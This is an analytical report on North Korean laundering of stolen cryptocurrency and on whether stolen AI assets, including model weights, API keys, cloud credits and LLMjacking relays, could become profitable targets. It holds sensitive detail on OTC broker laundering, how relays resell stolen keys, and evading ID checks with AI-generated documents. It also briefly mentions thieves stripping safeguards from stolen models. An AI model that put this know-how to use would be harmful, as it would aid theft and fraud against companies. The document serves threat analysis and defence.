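The cryptocurrency stolen from Binance has gone through the early steps quickly. In the first few days, the launderers used about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and made about 40,000 transactions, moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds, according to figures from the tracing firm Elliptic that Greig reports. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought they were using ordinary automation with some human oversight, rather than an AI agent.

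Large-scale mixing began about three weeks after the theft. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) reports that the hackers had mixed $149 million by then, about 90% of it in four days. By 27 November the total was $342 million, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). More than $600 million had also passed through THORChain, a decentralised exchange, though Elliptic warns that some of this money may have been counted twice.

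The FBI had publicly asked the operators of the computers behind THORChain to block the thieves' addresses. THORChain says it does not censor transactions or check customers' identities, and TRM Labs estimates that THORChain earned as much as $1 million in fees from the laundering. Elliptic says the launderers still need a broker or a similar service to turn the coins into cash, and Ari Redbord of TRM Labs expects the whole process to take months or even years.

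### Brokers, bank cards and goods

The brokers who buy the coins are called over-the-counter (OTC) traders because they deal privately with each customer, not on an exchange. Most of those who work with North Korea are in China. The hackers send USDT to the broker, who keeps a cut and pays out the rest in ordinary money, often yuan. The broker already has yuan in China, so no bank transfer connects the payment to the coins.

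The yuan often goes into bank accounts with UnionPay cards, China's main payment cards. The accounts are in Chinese citizens' names, but North Koreans control them. The MSMT found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from thefts or IT work. Brokers can also hand over cash or pay a supplier for goods. In 2023 US prosecutors charged Sim Hyon Sop, a North Korean banker, with conspiring with three OTC traders to launder stolen coins and pay Hong Kong front companies in dollars for goods North Korea wanted. Two of the traders, Wu Huihui and Cheng Hung Man, were reportedly still converting stolen coins six months later, in October. The MSMT's governments say they gave China names, bank details and other evidence about several such traders, and that China did not indicate it had acted on any of it.

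Some of the selling is small-scale. An employee of a cryptocurrency company told Owen and També that North Koreans sell about $7,000 in stablecoins at a time directly to individuals on peer-to-peer marketplaces. The launderers of the Bybit money split it into amounts as small as $30,000 so that they would lose little if one was frozen. They use accounts opened by "money mules", people who sell or rent out their identities, many of them in the Philippines, Indonesia and China. When one company holds a suspicious payment, the customer may send it 50 to 70 complaints, some with curses in Chinese.

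Other sales take place on Telegram, where Chinese-language "guarantee marketplaces" hold the payment until both strangers have kept their side of the deal. Elliptic traced some of the cryptocurrency stolen from WazirX, an Indian exchange, in 2024 to private deals on two of these marketplaces. It could not see the terms, but the sellers may have been exchanging the coins for cash.

This system can handle more money than it once seemed able to. In March 2025, CoinDesk (2025) calculated from TRM Labs' figures that North Korea had needed to convert at least $51 million a month since 2017, and described converting billions as difficult. The MSMT believes the hackers had probably cashed out all the stolen Bybit money by September 2025, which would be about $200 million a month. One broker in Hong Kong had handled more than $100 million of it by April, and a broker in Russia cashed out at least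 $60 million in stolen coins, some of them from Bybit.

### Paying with stablecoins directly

North Korea can avoid the brokers if a seller will take stablecoins. At the time of the Bybit theft, Redbord knew of no case in which it had paid for anything abroad in cryptocurrency. Seven months later the MSMT listed several deals or attempted deals in USDT:

- In 2024 North Korea's main arms exporter, the 221 General Bureau, had a contract to sell portable air-defence missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million.
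- The same year, a procurement agent tried to sell several tons of gold for about $300 million.
- In January 2025 an official sold military communications equipment to a customer in Laos, who paid partly in USDT.
- A North Korean company, Sinyang, tried to pay for Russian fuel in 2024.
- The agent with the gold planned to buy an armoured vehicle for nearly $1 million in 2025.

In the first three of these, North Korea is the seller and would receive stablecoins rather than spend them. The other two are purchases, but the MSMT describes only an attempt and an intention, and doesn't say that the money was stolen. The five cases show that North Korean officials are comfortable using USDT as a currency, but they are weak evidence that the country spends much of its stolen cryptocurrency directly on weapons or fuel. For a state under sanctions, USDT is easier to move than cash, but Tether can freeze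 it, so it is a poor way to hold billions of dollars.

### When the loot changes hands

In most descriptions of the Binance laundering, the North Koreans move the coins themselves. The FBI said it had observed TraderTraitor converting the stolen funds into ether, and Pierce Vaughn of Chainalysis attributes the automated system to the same group. Michael Barnhart of DTEX disagrees. He told Greig that TraderTraitor immediately passes what it steals to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. On his account, the launderers bear all the risk that the funds will be frozen or traced, and analysts are mistaking them for North Koreans.

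The ledger alone can't show whether the thieves still control the stolen coins, because an address doesn't show who holds its key. If the thieves gave the keys to someone else within an hour, the ledger would look the same. Investigators have to infer a handover from changes in behaviour. For example, the stolen coins may start to mix with the proceeds of investment scams, or the accounts may be accessed from different devices.

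Elliptic believes, on this kind of evidence, that coins from North Korean thefts often change owners on the Bitcoin blockchain, which would be after the first swaps and bridges and so later than Barnhart says. ZeroShadow's investigators told Owen and També that after the Bybit theft TraderTraitor had Chinese crime groups launder the money and return cash, while other North Korean groups launder their own. TRM Labs' *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft* also describes the cashing out as outsourced. The MSMT says North Koreans often launder money themselves and also pay outsiders to do it.

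Other sources therefore support Barnhart's claim that outsiders do much of the laundering for TraderTraitor. It is less clear that they buy the stolen coins outright for a lump sum. If they take a commission and return the cash, they are providing a service, and North Korea still bears the loss if the coins are frozen on the way. Barnhart has tracked these groups for years, but he didn't point to a record of an outright sale.

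The Binance theft was so large that a laundering syndicate is unlikely to have paid North Korea for the coins in a lump sum. All Chinese-language laundering networks together handled an estimated $16.1 billion in 2025, or about $44 million a day, according to Chainalysis figures reported by The Record. The Binance coins that weren't frozen were worth nearly 80 days of that volume. A syndicate could have agreed to take them, but it would probably have had to pay in instalments or after selling them, so North Korea would have shared some of the risk.

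If Barnhart is right about even part of the loot, North Korea already sells stolen goods wholesale to regular customers, who know the goods are stolen, buy them at a discount and take on the risks. A freeze after the handover would cost the state nothing on that sale, though the buyers might offer less for the next haul. But these buyers deal in cryptocurrency, which has a public price and which they can check in seconds and resell in small amounts, so they would not necessarily want anything else a hacker could steal.

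### What North Korea keeps

The brokers' discount is the least certain part of the calculation. The MSMT and Owen and També say only that brokers take a cut or buy at a discount, without giving a percentage. The published estimates range widely:

- In some transactions North Korea received only a third of the coins' value, according to a February 2022 study by the Center for a New American Security, which RUSI's *Crypto crash threatens North Korea's stolen funds* (2022) cites.
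- Chinese "Black U" dealers, who knowingly buy criminal stablecoins, pay 10% to 20% below the normal rate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Money Launderers Drive Global Ecosystem Worth $82bn*.
- The security researcher Tay Monahan allowed 15% for freezes, fees and brokers together, and called that optimistic, meaning that North Korea may have lost less. Her estimate appears in CryptoSlate's *North Korea’s hackers could have laundered as much as $1.5 billion*.

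The first estimate is nearly five years old and covers only some deals. The Black U range is more recent and close to Monahan's figure, but it describes criminal money in general. North Korean coins may sell for less because the buyer also risks US sanctions. Using 10% to 20% for North Korea is therefore an assumption, and the table includes the older estimate as a low case.

| | Bybit, 2025 | Binance, 2026 |
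|---|---|---|
| Stolen | $1.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Frozen or recovered | $0.04 billion | $2.85 billion |
| Left to sell | $1.46 billion | $3.45 billion |
| Income at a 10% discount | $1.3 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Income at a 20% discount | $1.2 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Income if brokers pay one-third | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion |

If brokers took a discount of 10% to 20%, North Korea would keep about 80% to 90% of the Bybit loot but less than half of the Binance loot, because the freezes cost it far more than the discount would.

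The Binance column may still be too high. TRM Labs valued the coins the thieves still held on 30 October at $2.4 billion, about $1 billion less than the amount left to sell in the table. Some of the difference may be in coins they had not yet swapped, and they probably lost some of it by trading so much so fast. Applying the same discounts to $2.4 billion gives an income of $1.9 billion to $2.2 billion.

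Prices have also fallen. TRM Labs' figure covered more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin. CoinLab's page about the coinjoins displayed prices of $1,596 for ether and $58,410 for bitcoin. At those prices, the coins would be worth about $1.7 billion, and North Korea would receive $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion for them. If North Korea sold them to Chinese launderers for a fixed sum in the first hours, the launderers have taken the loss from the fall in prices.

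Even the table's lowest figure for Binance, $1.2 billion, is more than twice what North Korea earned from all its recorded exports in 2025.

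## The view that cryptocurrency will stay the better target

North Korea's hackers know how to steal cryptocurrency and have regular buyers for it. They may therefore see little reason to start stealing AI assets, which would be harder to sell and would probably earn less.

This view rests partly on the claim that stolen models are hard to profit from. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay on AI security, Banerjee argues that a thief could not make money by running a stolen frontier model as a paid service, because even a state such as Russia lacks the hardware to match the developer's prices. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but few governments are competing to build the most advanced AI, and those few would gain little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Banerjee makes an exception for unreleased models that could speed up a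 buyer's own AI research.

The other part of the argument is that criminals rarely change a method that works. Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue in RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* that criminals innovate only when it raises profits or restores profits that defenders have cut. The paper is about ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. Ransomware boomed in the late 2010s using techniques that were nearly a decade old. The business model had changed, and now included cryptocurrency as a reliable way to collect the money. Ransomware gangs have since stolen huge amounts of company data, some of it valuable intellectual property, but lack the staff and knowledge to sort through it.

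Neither essay addresses whether North Korea would choose cryptocurrency over AI assets. The view that it would is an inference from their arguments and from North Korea's thefts so far. North Korea's history fits the second argument only loosely. It formed its cryptocurrency team in 2016–17, while its hackers were still robbing banks, so a state that is short of money may try a new target before the old one stops being profitable.

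### Six tests of good loot

How easily a thief can turn something into money depends on the six questions in the table. A "yes" is good for the thief.

| Test | Coins | API keys | Compute credits | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does possession give control? | Yes | Yes, while the key works | Only with control of the account | Yes, with suitable hardware |
| Is there a market price? | Yes, public and constantly updated | Informal, and below the provider's own price | Informal, and below face value | No |
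| Is a buyer always available? | Yes | Often | Sometimes | No, perhaps only a few states |
| Is the owner unable to cancel it? | Yes for bitcoin and ether, no for most stablecoins | No | No | Yes |
| Can the thief sell it in parts? | Yes, in any amount | Yes, by usage | Yes, by usage | Only as whole copies or paid access |
| Does it keep its value? | Mostly, though prices swing | No | No, it is often time-limited | No, newer models overtake it |

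Bitcoin and ether are the best targets overall, but stolen weights can't be cancelled either, since a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could even remove the model's safeguards and pass on the altered version. The developer might still recognise the model if the buyer offered it to the public. Banerjee suggests training a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, which the developer could then try on a suspected copy.

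The greater difficulty is finding a buyer and agreeing on a price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there was no known sale to set a price. A market could develop. Lyne and MacColl describe Leak Bazaar, a criminal marketplace that opened in March 2026 to sell data from ransomware attacks. But the buyer of a frontier model would need a great deal of money and computing hardware, and may not want to buy from such a marketplace.

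A thief can sell stolen cryptocurrency in parts, which limits the possible loss in any one deal. North Korean hackers typically launder coins in chunks of about $500,000, according to Chainalysis figures in The Record. Part of an AI model's weights file, however, is useless to a buyer. The thief could sell the whole file several times, but each buyer would have less of an advantage and could resell it too.

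Weights also lose value as it gets cheaper to train an equally capable model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates that the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a buyer who waited two years could train an equivalent for a sixteenth of the cost. The buyer of a stolen model must also pay to run it, which can cost more than training it did.

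The security researcher Sella Nevo is less sure that weights lose their value so quickly. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo says the loss depends on what the thief wants them for, and that a stolen model might put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise be. A buyer that far behind might pay well for a model its developer had already replaced, but North Korea would benefit only if it could find such a buyer and reach a deal.

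### What a skilled team gives up

Even if stolen weights would sell, stealing them takes time that the hackers could spend robbing a cryptocurrency exchange. This opportunity cost is high for North Korea's best teams because thefts from exchanges pay so well. Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* describes these break-ins as labour-intensive at every phase, from researching the staff to laundering the coins, but "extraordinarily productive". The Binance operation took about five months.

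The teams are also specialised. *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* (2026), from CrowdStrike, concludes that a group the company once tracked as one is now three separate units. PRESSURE CHOLLIMA is CrowdStrike's name for TraderTraitor, and GOLDEN CHOLLIMA carries out smaller cryptocurrency thefts more regularly. The third unit, which kept the original name, spies on defence, manufacturing and logistics companies. The units share tools, so their skills are not confined to one kind of target, but moving the cryptocurrency specialists to AI companies would take them away from the work they do best.

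According to the MSMT, TraderTraitor stole about $2.58 billion in cryptocurrency in the 21 months to September 2025, or $123 million a month. At that rate, it would steal about $610 million in five months, and keep about $490 million of it if brokers took a 20% discount. If the whole group spent those five months on an AI company instead, it would need to earn roughly $490 million from the theft to match that.

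Stealing weights probably wouldn't need the whole group, but the number of teams in TraderTraitor is not public. If it had five equally productive teams, one team would make about $100 million from cryptocurrency in five months, the same as the low end of Banerjee's price for weights. The cryptocurrency figure comes from a 21-month average, so it already accounts for failed attempts, while Banerjee's price applies only if the thieves get the weights and find a buyer. If they had a one-in-four chance of doing both, the expected income at that price would be $25 million.

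The average may also overstate what North Korea would lose by moving one team. Few exchanges hold billions of dollars, and a fifth team looking for a way into them may bring in less than the first did. The opportunity cost is therefore high if TraderTraitor has more good targets than its people can pursue, and much lower otherwise.

### Most of the money comes from a few thefts

TRM Labs attributes $9.1 billion of North Korea's $12.8 billion to five thefts, from Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin. Binance accounts for about half of the total. The other 95 incidents averaged $39 million.

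The first half of 2026 was quieter but followed the same pattern. North Korea stole about $643 million, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*. Of that, $577 million came from two thefts in April, from Drift and KelpDAO, which offer financial services through programs on a blockchain. Among all cryptocurrency thefts in those six months, not just North Korea's, break-ins to the systems and credentials that control the money made up about 15% of incidents but 76% of losses.

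Such uneven income makes it risky to take a good team off cryptocurrency, even for a few months. If a team had a one-in-ten chance of repeating the Bybit theft, its expected income would be $150 million, or $120 million after a 20% discount. That is more than it would get from a guaranteed $100 million sale of model weights.

North Korea also seems to be carrying out fewer but larger thefts. It made 74% fewer attacks in 2025 than the year before but stole 51% more, according to Chainalysis figures in DL News' *Bigger attacks, fewer targets*. The fall in the number of attacks is less certain than the rise in the amount stolen, because small thefts are easy to miss. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* attributes 79 incidents to North Korea in 2025 alone and cites the researcher Taylor Monahan's count of 263 since 2016, while TRM Labs counts 100 since 2017. Adding many small thefts would greatly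 increase the number of attacks but barely change where the money comes from.

North Korea already supplements its few huge thefts with steadier income from its IT workers' wages and GOLDEN CHOLLIMA's smaller thefts, which CrowdStrike suggests give the regime a baseline income. It may therefore have less need for steady income from AI assets, though they could in principle provide it. In late 2024, GOLDEN CHOLLIMA used fake recruitment to get into a European financial technology company, then reached the company's cloud account and the settings that control who can use it, and used this access to divert the company's cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike reported only the theft of cryptocurrency, though the hackers may have taken other things too.

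### What could make coins less attractive

Stablecoin issuers may learn to freeze stolen coins even faster than they did after the Binance theft. If so, Lyne and MacColl's argument implies that the hackers will eventually look for something else to steal. The hackers are a long way from that point. Even if 90% of the Binance loot had been out of their reach, they would have kept about $630 million.

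Cryptocurrency targets may also become harder to rob. In December 2025 Chainalysis said that blockchain-based financial services had become better at detecting attacks, responding to them and sometimes reversing them, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. Four months later North Korean hackers robbed two such services, Drift and KelpDAO. Exchanges may do better after Binance, but AI companies can improve their security too, and only a few of them have frontier models. Banerjee points out that a first theft of weights would probably lead developers to tighten their security, so the thieves might get only one chance.

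The case for targeting cryptocurrency is much weaker for North Korea's less skilled hackers, who don't have the option of a billion-dollar theft. Hutchins (2026), in *Inside Lazarus*, describes a group he calls HexagonalRodent, which sends infected coding tests to individual developers. It may have 31 operators in six teams. In the first three months of 2026, they copied details of 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets from 2,726 developers' computers. The wallets held up to $12 million, or about $130,000 per operator per month. The group's actual income was probably much lower, because hardware devices protected many of the wallets. An operator at this level would lose little income by spending a few days on something else.

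HexagonalRodent still concentrates on wallets and passwords. Hutchins found an internal web page that seems to let managers compare teams and their members. It lists the wallets each person has stolen and how much those wallets hold. If managers judge their staff by this page, an operator gets no credit for stealing an API key unless it leads to a wallet.

But the operators may collect API keys without trying to. HexagonalRodent's malware copies the contents of password managers and browsers' password stores, where developers may also keep API keys. More skilled hackers who pose as recruiters for AI and cryptocurrency companies take login credentials and source code from their targets' current employers, according to Help Net Security's *Crypto theft in 2025* (2025). Programmers sometimes leave keys in source code, so a thief who takes the code may get them with almost no extra effort.

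A hacker inside an exchange has good reason not to use or sell such a key, because an unexpected bill could alert the company to the break-in. Stolen credentials can also be more useful for reaching new victims. HexagonalRodent infected the developer of fast-draft, an add-on for a code editor, on 9 March 2026. By 18 March, a tampered version was installing the group's malware on other people's computers. Hutchins suspects the hackers had searched their stolen credentials for access to software they could use this way.

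Neither reason applies once an operator has emptied a developer's wallet and has no other use for the computer. Any working API key left over from the theft is then extra income if someone can sell it before the owner cancels it.

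## The view that API keys and cloud credits are already saleable

Criminals already sell stolen access to AI models at advertised prices and take payment in cryptocurrency. North Korea could sell access the same way, without finding a government that wants to buy a whole frontier model.

Security researchers call this kind of theft token jacking or LLMjacking. The second name refers to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), the name dates from May 2024, when researchers published the first cases. AI companies bill by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word, so a thief with a working key can keep adding to the owner's bill.

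North Korea looks well placed to supply this market. Its hackers already copy password stores from thousands of programmers' computers, its launderers deal with Chinese-speaking traders on Telegram, and its officials are used to taking payment in USDT. Ordinary customers would also be paying with coins that no exchange had reported stolen, so Tether would have little reason to freeze them.

### From a stolen key to a paying customer

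Thieves find API keys in code that programmers have published by mistake and in badly protected shared folders. They also use infostealers, malware that copies passwords, keys and session tokens from a computer. Okta, which manages logins for businesses, says some newer infostealers look specifically for OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

An infostealer takes far more than AI logins, so thieves use software to pick out those logins and check which still work. They can then sell them directly. Gizmodo's *There’s a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes Telegram sellers who offer round-the-clock support, refunds and bulk discounts. Refunds matter to buyers because an account's real owner may lock them out the next day.

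Other stolen keys go to relay services, which sell access through a pool of keys and accounts. Customers send requests to the relay, which forwards them to the AI company through one of its accounts and passes back the answers. If the AI company closes that account, the relay switches to another. Setting up a relay takes little original software. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 relays and found that 11 ran on open-source programs, mainly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI, which also have legitimate uses.

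Chinese developers call these relays "transfer stations". Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a supply chain in which most participants handle only one or two steps. Account merchants supply the relays, and resellers repackage their access for shoppers on sites such as Taobao. A North Korean team could therefore sell keys in bulk to a few relay operators without dealing with the public, much as it sells stolen coins to brokers.

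Stolen keys compete with other cheap access, though. Relay operators collect free credit by registering accounts in bulk, resell other people's unused allowances, and split one $200 subscription among several customers. Some send requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Relays also use accounts paid for with stolen credit cards, but Qian says it is difficult to verify how many.

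Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that many relays use stolen credentials because they can't profit by buying at full price and selling at a discount. Relays indeed can't profit that way, but they have several other ways to avoid paying full price, so a low price alone is poor evidence that a relay uses stolen keys.

### What investigators have found

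The most direct evidence comes from victims' bills. Unit 42 has handled cases in which a company accidentally exposed its credentials and thieves added them to a relay within minutes. The charges reached nearly $1 million before the company discovered and stopped the theft. In some cases, Unit 42 traced huge numbers of requests to sites running NewAPI, and one of those sites had a public page listing models and prices, which connects the stolen access to a business that was selling it.

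Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's security firm Mandiant, also draws on work for victims, including financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies. Some of them faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026). The total reached as much as $1 million for some businesses, according to Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026).

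These investigators can see what the thieves used and what it cost, but companies rarely hire them over a small bill, so their cases are probably much larger than the typical theft. Okta lists three losses: nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000. The largest may also be one of Unit 42's cases, so counting each report separately could overstate the number of million-dollar thefts.

Okta also searched a batch of infostealer data for AI logins. A Telegram channel had given away the data, taken from 5,871 computers in 162 countries, on 2 August 2026. Criminals release such samples to attract paying subscribers. Okta found thousands of unexpired session tokens but only 24 working API keys, or about one for every 245 computers.

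Okta's claim that most of the computers had AI-related session tokens is true only if it counts general Google logins, which it found on 4,144 computers and which also open email and other services. Tokens for Anthropic were on 404 computers, about 7% of the total, and 164 of the 561 tokens had not expired. Even those might not have worked, because a company can end a session early or accept connections only from its own network. But criminals may keep their best data for subscribers, so a free sample could understate the supply of keys.

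In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 against honeypots, decoy AI systems left open to attract hackers. They linked some of the activity to silver.inc, a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

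The 35,000 sessions are a poor measure of silver.inc's business. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for ways into companies' internal systems. The traffic connected to silver.inc targeted unprotected AI servers more than stolen keys, and Cohen and Fogel do not give silver.inc's sales. Morin cites the same investigation as proof that token jacking has become a commercial business, so the two articles are not independent evidence of that.

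### What access sells for

Discounts vary with the source of the access. The often-repeated figure of 70% to 90% comes from Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, not from the study of infected computers. Okta looked at advertisements for discounted AI services, many of them based on free trials and credits. In China, Qian found that $1 worth of usage commonly sold for 1 yuan, about 14% of the official price, and that some relays charged 10% or less.

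Other sellers charge a flat monthly fee. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Jet Night offers "unlimited" access for about $60 a month and that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. An earlier relay charged $30 a month. Information Security Buzz reports that the relay used more than 2 billion tokens in four and a half days, at an estimated cost of nearly $50,000 to the owners of the stolen keys.

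That estimate is probably too high. Most of it is for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model, at an average of $45 per million tokens. Anthropic charged $15 per million for text that users sent and $75 for text that the model wrote, so $45 is the right average only if the amounts were equal. In long conversations, users' software usually sends much more text than it gets back, because it resends the earlier messages with each new one.

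| Seller | Price | Main source of access |
|---|---|---|
| silver.inc | 40% to 60% of the official price | Unprotected AI servers |
| Relays in China | Usually 10% to 30% of the official price | Free credit, shared subscriptions and some stolen or fraudulent accounts |
| Poison Claude | 5% to 15% of the official price | Promotional cloud credits |
| Jet Night | About $60 a month | Stolen keys, according to Google |
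| Earlier relay | $30 a month | Stolen keys |

A flat fee makes it hard to work out a thief's income from the victim's bill. If a Jet Night customer used $2,000 worth of AI in a month, the seller would get 3% of that. A light user might pay more than the usage was worth.

### Who buys

Many customers are developers in countries the AI companies do not serve, especially China. Anthropic has blocked users there for years, and in September 2025 it also barred companies majority-owned by businesses in unsupported countries. A relay lets these developers connect without a way around internet blocks and pay through Alipay or WeChat instead of with a foreign bank card.

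University researchers use relays too. Zhang and colleagues checked the published code of papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called AI models through an API, 21 used at least one unofficial relay. They then searched for the same services elsewhere and found 187 papers that had used relays, mostly by researchers at institutions in places such as China. These buyers want a cheap, working model, and many probably do not know how the relay got its access.

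Lower prices also attract relay customers in countries with official access. Coding agents can use large amounts of text on a single task, so a developer who pays by the token may save hundreds of dollars with a relay. Criminals have a further reason to use relays, because a relay can hide their internet address from the AI company and usually doesn't require identification. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums runs on stolen keys.

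The largest potential customers are companies that want to distill models, which means training one model on another's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic described a proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts for this purpose. Qian points out that relay operators can also save their ordinary customers' requests and the models' answers and sell both as training data. Some Chinese developers say relays make their real profit this way, but nobody has verified how widespread the practice is. If the developers are right, a relay could pay more for keys than its low prices suggest.

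Customers have reason to distrust what they are buying. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections sold by three relays, and 11 failed a check of whether the model was the one advertised. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google but about 37% through the relays. Four of the study's 17 relays had closed by the time it came out. Buyers struggle to tell honest access to a good model from a cheap substitute, which helps keep prices low for all sellers.

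### Selling promotional credits

To sell compute credits, a thief has to let customers use the account that holds them. Poison Claude does this with bonus credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers. It buys accounts with unused credit, adds them to a pool and sends its customers' requests through them.

Okta found that Poison Claude's business depended on these credits, probably from fraudulent registrations, although Gizmodo mentions it alongside markets for stolen logins. A configuration mistake revealed that Poison Claude had 881 users. If each had paid $60 a month, the price of Jet Night, it would have taken in about $53,000 a month, roughly what five of North Korea's best-paid IT workers earn.

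Start-up credits are much larger. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 and Anthropic up to $100,000, but applicants have to convince the company that they have a real business. Another relay, Ecomagent, claims to use start-up credits. Okta found a trace of Google's cloud service in an example on Ecomagent's website, but not in the relay's answers when it tested them.

This type of fraud would suit North Korea's IT workers better than its hackers. The IT workers already invent professional histories and rent other people's identities, and could use the same skills to invent a start-up. At 10% of the official price, a $350,000 credit would bring in $35,000, or three and a half months' pay for a worker earning $10,000 a month. A $100 credit would bring in only $10, so the worker would need 1,000 new accounts a month to earn $10,000.

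Automated registration makes such numbers possible. Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for one AI video company's free trial from 251 internet addresses. Okta dates the attempts from June 2023 to July 2026, but *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), also written for Okta, says they happened in one month of 2026. The "2023" may be a typing error. The attempts may not all have succeeded, and AI companies can close fake accounts in bulk.

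In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, account merchants can get around such checks with AI-generated documents or by paying people in poorer countries to complete them. North Korea could do the same, but each account would then cost more, perhaps too much to justify creating one for a small promotional credit.

### Hijacked cloud accounts and mining

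A thief who takes over a company's cloud account can do more than use its existing credits. According to Unit 42, a senior developer's login may let the thief create keys, switch on new models, remove spending limits and turn off alerts. Criminal brokers already sell such logins. GOLDEN CHOLLIMA had similar access in its 2024 theft from a European financial technology company.

The thief can also use the account to mine cryptocurrency. Some blockchains reward people with new coins for running the calculations that keep the network secure, so the thief can turn computing power into cryptocurrency without a relay or a customer.

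North Korea has used cryptocurrency mining to launder money. *APT43* (Plan, Ta and colleagues, 2023) describes how a North Korean espionage group bought mining power from commercial services and had the new coins sent to a wallet it chose. Mandiant calls the group APT43, and it largely matches Kimsuky. The new coins had no connection on the blockchain to the coins the group had paid with, which may have helped it avoid mixers, which police were watching more closely, according to CyberScoop.

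But APT43 rented the computing power rather than stealing it. According to The Block's *North Korean group used crypto to launder stolen funds*, Mandiant's full report said the group "likely" paid with stolen bitcoin and most likely used the proceeds to fund its own spying. The case is good evidence that North Korean hackers understand mining, but it does not show that they have made money from hijacked cloud accounts.

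Mining cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts would probably pay badly. In 2022 the cloud-security company Sysdig estimated that hackers earned $1 in mined coins for every $53 that their mining cost the victims. At that rate, hackers who ran up a $1 million bill would earn about $19,000. Ethereum, the most valuable coin that people could mine with the graphics chips in many cloud computers, ended mining the same year.

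Selling $1 million worth of AI access at even 10% of the official price would bring in five times as much as cryptomining, which gives thieves a good reason to switch. Morin of Sysdig calls LLMjacking "the new cryptomining". Mining remains useful to a thief who cannot find a buyer, or who will accept fewer coins to get clean ones.

### How many keys would match the Bybit theft

A thief earns less than $1 million from a key that runs up a $1 million bill. At the per-token prices of silver.inc and the Chinese relays, customers would pay about 10% to 60% of the official price, or $100,000 to $600,000. The relay would keep some of that, and the thief would get the rest.

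After early freezes and recoveries, the Bybit hackers had about $1.46 billion in coins left to sell. To match that amount, before paying intermediaries in either case, they would need roughly 2,400 to 14,600 keys that each ran up a $1 million bill. Bills that large are rare, so the table also shows smaller ones.

| Usage billed per key | Sales at 10% to 60% of the official price | Keys needed to match Bybit |
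|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 to $600,000 | About 2,400 to 14,600 |
| $100,000 | $10,000 to $60,000 | About 24,000 to 146,000 |
| $25,000 | $2,500 to $15,000 | About 97,000 to 584,000 |

At the rate in Okta's sample, finding 2,400 to 14,600 keys would mean infecting about 600,000 to 3.6 million computers. Hackers who targeted programmers would find keys more often, and one break-in at a large company could yield many at once. Even so, very few of those keys would allow $1 million of spending before somebody noticed.

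The relays would also struggle to find enough customers. gogoduck912, an anonymous blogger, guesses that the whole relay market might be worth ten times the $50 million annual revenue of OpenRouter, a legitimate seller of access to many models, or $500 million a year. On that very rough guess, matching the Bybit theft would take nearly three years of the whole market's sales, with no share for other suppliers. Selling so many keys faster would probably lower the price.

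The comparison is much more favourable for North Korea's smaller operations. HexagonalRodent, the group that sends infected coding tests, copied wallets holding up to $12 million in early 2026. To match that, the group would need 20 to 120 keys, each with a $1 million bill. That is still a lot of keys for one group, but it would not have to take over the entire market.

Keys stolen from HexagonalRodent's victims might provide useful extra income. If the 2,726 computers it infected had working keys at the same rate as those in Okta's sample, the group would have got about 11. If each key allowed $25,000 of usage, they would have brought in $28,000 to $165,000 before the relay's share. Developers are much more likely to have API keys than most computer users, so the group might have found ten times as many, which would raise the income to between $275,000 and $1.65 million.

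Even the higher figure is only about 14% of the most the wallets could have held, but the hackers could earn it without infecting any more computers.

### How owners can limit the loss

A spending cap is the simplest way to make a stolen key less valuable. If a key stops working after $1,000 of usage, a relay can earn only about $100 to $600 from it at the prices above. Matching the Bybit theft would then take millions of keys. OpenAI and Anthropic let customers set caps, but many AI services bill after use and do not limit usage by default, because a sudden stop could interrupt a customer's business.

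Some caps are also less strict than customers expect. Willison wants AI companies to offer limits that stop an application as soon as it has spent a chosen amount. A thief with only an ordinary key could do little about such a limit, but one with an administrator's login might remove it, so customers also need to restrict who can change their billing settings.

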